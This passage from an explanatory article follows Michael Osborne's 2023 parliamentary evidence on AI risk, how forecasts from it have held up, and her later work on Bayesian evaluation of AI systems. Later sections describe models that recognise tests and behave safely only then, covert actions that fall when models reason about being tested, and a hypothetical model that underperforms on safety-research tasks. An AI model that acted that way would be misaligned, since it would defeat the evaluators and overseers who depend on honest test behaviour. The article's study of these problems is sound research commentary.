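Tangermann, in *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly Than Nuclear Weapons*, kept the "if" in Osborne's statement. However, the article attributed to Cohen the argument that people need to be able to "pull the plug". Metcalfe had suggested this, and Cohen had explained why it might fail. The article also reported that both witnesses expected AI more capable than humans "as soon as the end of the century". Osborne had said that it might come within the century, and Cohen had said that there was a small chance of it in five years.

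Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, misunderstood a different point. Its article *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* presents "bionic duckweed" as a result of over-reliance on AI. Osborne had used the phrase for the old excuse that there is no need to electrify transport now because someone will eventually engineer a weed that makes good biofuel. She thought people were treating AI as the same kind of excuse (Q11).

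### What the committee made of it

In August 2023 the committee, by then called the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The report set out twelve challenges for policymakers and listed existential risk last. The section on existential risk presents Osborne as believing that the extinction warnings researchers and developers issued in May 2023 could come true, although she had given evidence four months earlier. It also quotes Cohen's remark about a button on Mars. It then describes the views of sceptics, including a technology journalist who had suggested that ideas that sound like bad science fiction may be bad science fiction.

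The committee also quoted Osborne on bias, jobs, health service paperwork and international principles. It used her description of generative AI as able to "use tech in the place of a human being", where "tech" is probably a transcriber's error for "text". But the committee was less alarmed than either witness. It described AI as similar to other technologies and did not believe that governments could deliver a pause in developing certain kinds of AI.

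In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee accepted the government's assessment that existential risks were "high impact but low probability". It wanted regulators to focus on present harms and the national security services to take main responsibility for existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The section on existential risk cites neither Osborne nor Cohen.

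Both witnesses had hoped for international rules, but the committee thought a global regime for AI neither realistic nor desirable. Because nobody can fully explain the way many AI models reach their answers, it also told regulators to give priority to testing the models' outputs, a method Cohen had said would not help much against a catastrophe.

Ministers have since moved closer to Osborne's opening advice. In April 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the hearing, however, Osborne was agreeing with a case-by-case approach that the government had already proposed in July 2022, so the ministers' position is not evidence of her influence.

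### The forecasts nearly four years later

Osborne called predicting the future "a mug's game" (Q5), but when Bell pressed her, she made one forecast with confidence, that AI was unlikely to compete with people at leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion for at least five years (Q48). That period ends in January 2028, but the forecast has already proved wrong about persuasion.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, which was released seven weeks after the hearing. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did about as well as people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*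 (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues compared a model with people who were paid if they succeeded. The model was better at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers.

Osborne's forecast about negotiation was already debatable when she made it. Two months before the hearing, Meta had announced that its program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain over alliances. Osborne had told Clark that games suit AI unusually well because their rules are clear and their data plentiful (Q21), and she could have made the same point about Cicero. Leadership and mentoring depend on long relationships, which neither a short debate nor a quiz can test. Later in 2023, she and Frey became less confident that the need for social skills would limit automation.

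She also told the committee that AI as capable as people might arrive this century, but was not an immediate prospect (Q21). That prediction has held, since no system yet matches people at everything. As evidence that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence", she said that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two sheets of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster (Q9). But current models now solve such puzzles easily, and they match or surpass skilled people in many kinds of technical work.

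Cohen was confident only that superhuman AI was several years away. He saw a small chance of it within five years and some chance that it would take another 60 (Q50, Q51). It is almost impossible for events by 2026 to contradict such a wide range. He more specifically doubted that AI would encroach on human work gradually (Q19), and American payroll records showing fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations are weak evidence against him. He also warned that the world might look much as it does now only months before superhuman AI arrives (Q51). If he is right, its absence in late 2026 is little guide to how soon it will come.

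## Measuring and governing AI systems, Osborne's work since 2023

If Cohen is right that the world may look ordinary until months before superhuman AI arrives, governments need another way to tell how close it is. Osborne's recent work examines how much testing can reveal about an AI system, and how to act under the uncertainty that remains.

### Two groups at Oxford

Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023) announced the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which began in September 2023. Osborne leads it with Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations and AI regulation. It combines policy analysis with machine learning to advise governments on regulation and technical standards, and trains researchers in both. According to the school's own account, *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the initiative's affiliates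 hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI safety institute.

In March 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years for technical research at the Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. Osborne also founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford, which works on measuring AI systems and making decisions under uncertainty.

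*Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), which Osborne wrote with Lennart Heim, Trager and five others, proposes regulating AI partly through the companies that rent out computing power. Heim and his colleagues concluded that information these companies mostly have already can indicate, without exposing confidential data, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. The companies could then keep records for governments, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules.

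A model cannot distort measurements of computing power by behaving well during a test. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so regulators still need to test the model itself.

### Safety claims with error bars

In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, Osborne calls AI "a real existential threat". Her greatest concern is that people's ability to build AI systems is improving faster than their ability to measure them. Informed observers disagree about what current models can do, and there is too little evidence to settle the disagreement. People make important decisions using single scores on fixed benchmarks, with no indication of how uncertain the scores are or when they stop applying.

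She made a similar case to general readers in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026), written with Fazl Barez, the Initiative's technical director. They argued that existing instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, they see better instruments as a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it.

She proposes repeated Bayesian inference as an alternative to the single score. Evaluators would revise their estimate of a model's abilities after each test and as the model changes.

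An invented example shows what this adds. A model attempts 10 tasks from a large pool and passes 8, so a benchmark would report 80%. Suppose the evaluators start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* passes in *n* tasks, their estimate of the true rate is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 9/12, or 75%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 94%. If the model passes 80 of 100 tasks, the benchmark score is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

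The difference matters for if-then commitments, which are promises to take a particular precaution if a model reaches a certain capability level. Several AI developers include them in their safety policies. Osborne points out that such a commitment is only as sound as the monitoring used to determine whether a model has met the condition.

Suppose a developer promises to tighten security if a model's true success rate exceeds 70%. If the model passes 8 times out of 10, the probability that its true rate exceeds 70% is about 69%. If it passes 80 times out of 100, the probability is more than 98%. If it passes only 6 times out of 10, there is still a 21% chance that its true rate is above 70%, but a developer that looked only at the score would not tighten security.

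The developer could instead promise to act once the chance of exceeding 70% is more than one in ten. Six passes in 10 tasks would then trigger the commitment, but with 100 tasks it would take 65. This gives the developer a reason to test more, because uncertainty makes the commitment easier to trigger.

These intervals assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Osborne warns that AI systems undermine the usual statistical assumptions because they learn, act in their surroundings and may change the processes that build them. The tasks can also violate these assumptions. If the 100 tasks were 10 puzzles in 10 trivial variants each, and the model always passed or failed all the variants of a puzzle together, they would provide only as much evidence as 10 tasks, and the interval would again be 48% to 94%.

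She also wants every safety claim to state when it expires, since developers keep updating their models. One simple method would be to count each old result as half a result after an update. The 80 passes in 100 would become 40 in 50, and the interval would widen to about 67% to 89%, which includes the trigger again. The hard part is choosing how much to discount old results. Osborne has long worked on changepoint detection, recognising from data that a process has started to behave differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says her algorithms have helped self-driving cars detect when roadworks may have made their maps wrong.

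Nobody can test a model in every situation, so she treats evaluation as a problem of experimental design. Evaluators should choose the next test by weighing what they expect to learn from it, given what they already believe, against its cost. In the example, another 100 tasks of the same kind with the same pass rate would narrow the interval only from 71–87% to about 74–85%, while a few tasks of a new kind might reveal a weakness or a dangerous ability that nobody had looked for.

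An old objection to Bayesian methods is that the answer depends on the prior. Suppose a second evaluator begins as if they had already seen four passes and four failures. After 8 passes in 10 tests, their estimate is 65%, below the trigger, while the first evaluator's is 75%. After 80 passes in 100, the estimates are 77% and 79%. The usual reply is that anyone who disagrees with a stated prior can inspect it and redo the calculation. Osborne similarly wants safety claims to be auditable. But the prior matters most when there are few tests, and the most realistic tests of dangerous abilities are likely to be slow and expensive. A developer that chose its own prior could therefore strongly influence whether it had to act.

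### AI that improves AI

Osborne thinks the most important question for AI governance may be whether, and how fast, AI will come to improve AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Capabilities could then grow faster than people can oversee them, and a system's successor might be in use before evaluators had finished testing the original. She asks where a system is on this path now, how sure anyone can be, and how long the answer will hold.

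Take an invented developer whose agents complete unaided 20% of the research tasks handed to them. Six months later, they complete 40%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Even if each figure came from only 100 independent tasks, the 95% intervals would be about 13% to 29% for the first and 31% to 50% for the second.

The choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty, because researchers decide which ones to give the agents. Suppose the agents consistently succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, but the share of easy tasks grows from one fifth to three fifths. The overall success rate would double from 20% to 40% even though the agents had not improved. Researchers who come to trust the agents may instead give them harder work, and the overall rate would then understate any improvement. A larger sample would not resolve this, but giving the agents the same set of tasks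 every few months would help.

The estimate also becomes outdated quickly. The success rate rose by an average of more than three percentage points a month. If the later figure came from 1,000 independent tasks, its interval would extend about three points either way, so another month of growth at that pace would put the true rate outside it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, so more AI involvement in research is not enough to establish it. The tasks that agents can't do also limit how much agents can speed up research. If the invented developer's research consisted entirely of tasks of equal length, and the agents did their 40% instantly, people would still have to do the other 60%, and research would go at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

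*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets out what better evidence would require. Evaluators would have to test successive systems over time to show that improvement is sustained. To show that a change in how systems improve caused the improvement, they would need controlled comparisons, such as continuing from the same starting point with and without the change. Running these comparisons on the leading models would mean paying for some very expensive work twice.

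### When a model recognises the test

The most serious difficulty for Osborne's programme, which she raises herself, is that AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. She asks whether test results can show, even in principle, how a system will behave in use.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that two systems with different aims can behave identically in tests but differently elsewhere. When this happens, no amount of data from the same kind of test can distinguish them. The agent in Osborne's 2022 paper likewise needed a new kind of experiment to find out where its reward came from.

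Suppose evaluators think there is a 1% chance that a model behaves safely only when it recognises a test. If such a model recognises every test, it will always pass, as a safe model would, so the probability is still 1% after a million passes. If it instead recognises nine tests in ten and always misbehaves in the tenth, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9, and 50 passes reduce the probability to about 0.005%. But if it misbehaves in only one in a hundred of the tests it fails to recognise, 50 passes reduce the probability only to about 0.95%. Adding realistic tests is therefore far more useful than adding recognisable ones, but rare misbehaviour still takes many tests to find.

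*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. In another experiment, models that reasoned explicitly about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and removing this reasoning could increase those actions, so some of the models' good behaviour was a response to the test.

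The UK AI Security Institute had more success in disguising its tests. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), its researchers used records of their staff's everyday work with a coding agent to recreate the tasks in a test environment, then asked models to tell tests from real use. With the institute's improved test environment, the models did little better than chance. That result applies to the models of early 2026 and, by Osborne's standard, needs an expiry date.

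A model's performance might also depend on the stated purpose of the work. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions present them as AI capabilities research, but only 40% of a matched set when the instructions present them as safety research.

More capabilities tasks would make the 60% more precise but reveal nothing about the 40%. The evaluators find the gap by giving comparable tasks different stated purposes, which fits Osborne's advice to choose tests for what evaluators would learn from them. This method is harder to apply to test recognition. Evaluators can vary what they tell a model about a task, but they also have to monitor real use to compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests.

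### Who does the measuring

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) criticise oversight based on measurement more generally. They argue that the tests are part of the same system as the technology they assess, and that the same competitive pressures shape both. Developers learn what evaluators look for, and their models come to do well on the tests without necessarily behaving the same way in use. Better tests can reduce this problem but not remove it.

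Osborne's proposals address part of this criticism. Expiry dates would stop developers from relying on an old test that their models have learned to pass, and choosing new tests based on what they would reveal makes them harder to prepare for. She also wants monitoring systems whose conclusions human overseers can question and safely overrule. But a company can still break a promise that has become expensive, even if the probability is calibrated, and if it chooses the tests, the prior and the trigger, it can influence the result at each step.

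She has long objected to leaving such decisions to the companies. In 2023 she signed open letters protesting against the rapid, unregulated change driven by the largest technology firms. The University of Oxford reports that her first priority for new funding would be to have democratic societies steer AI, not only those firms. Outside evaluators can check a company's measurements of its own models only if the company gives them access to its models and records, whether by choice or because governments require it.
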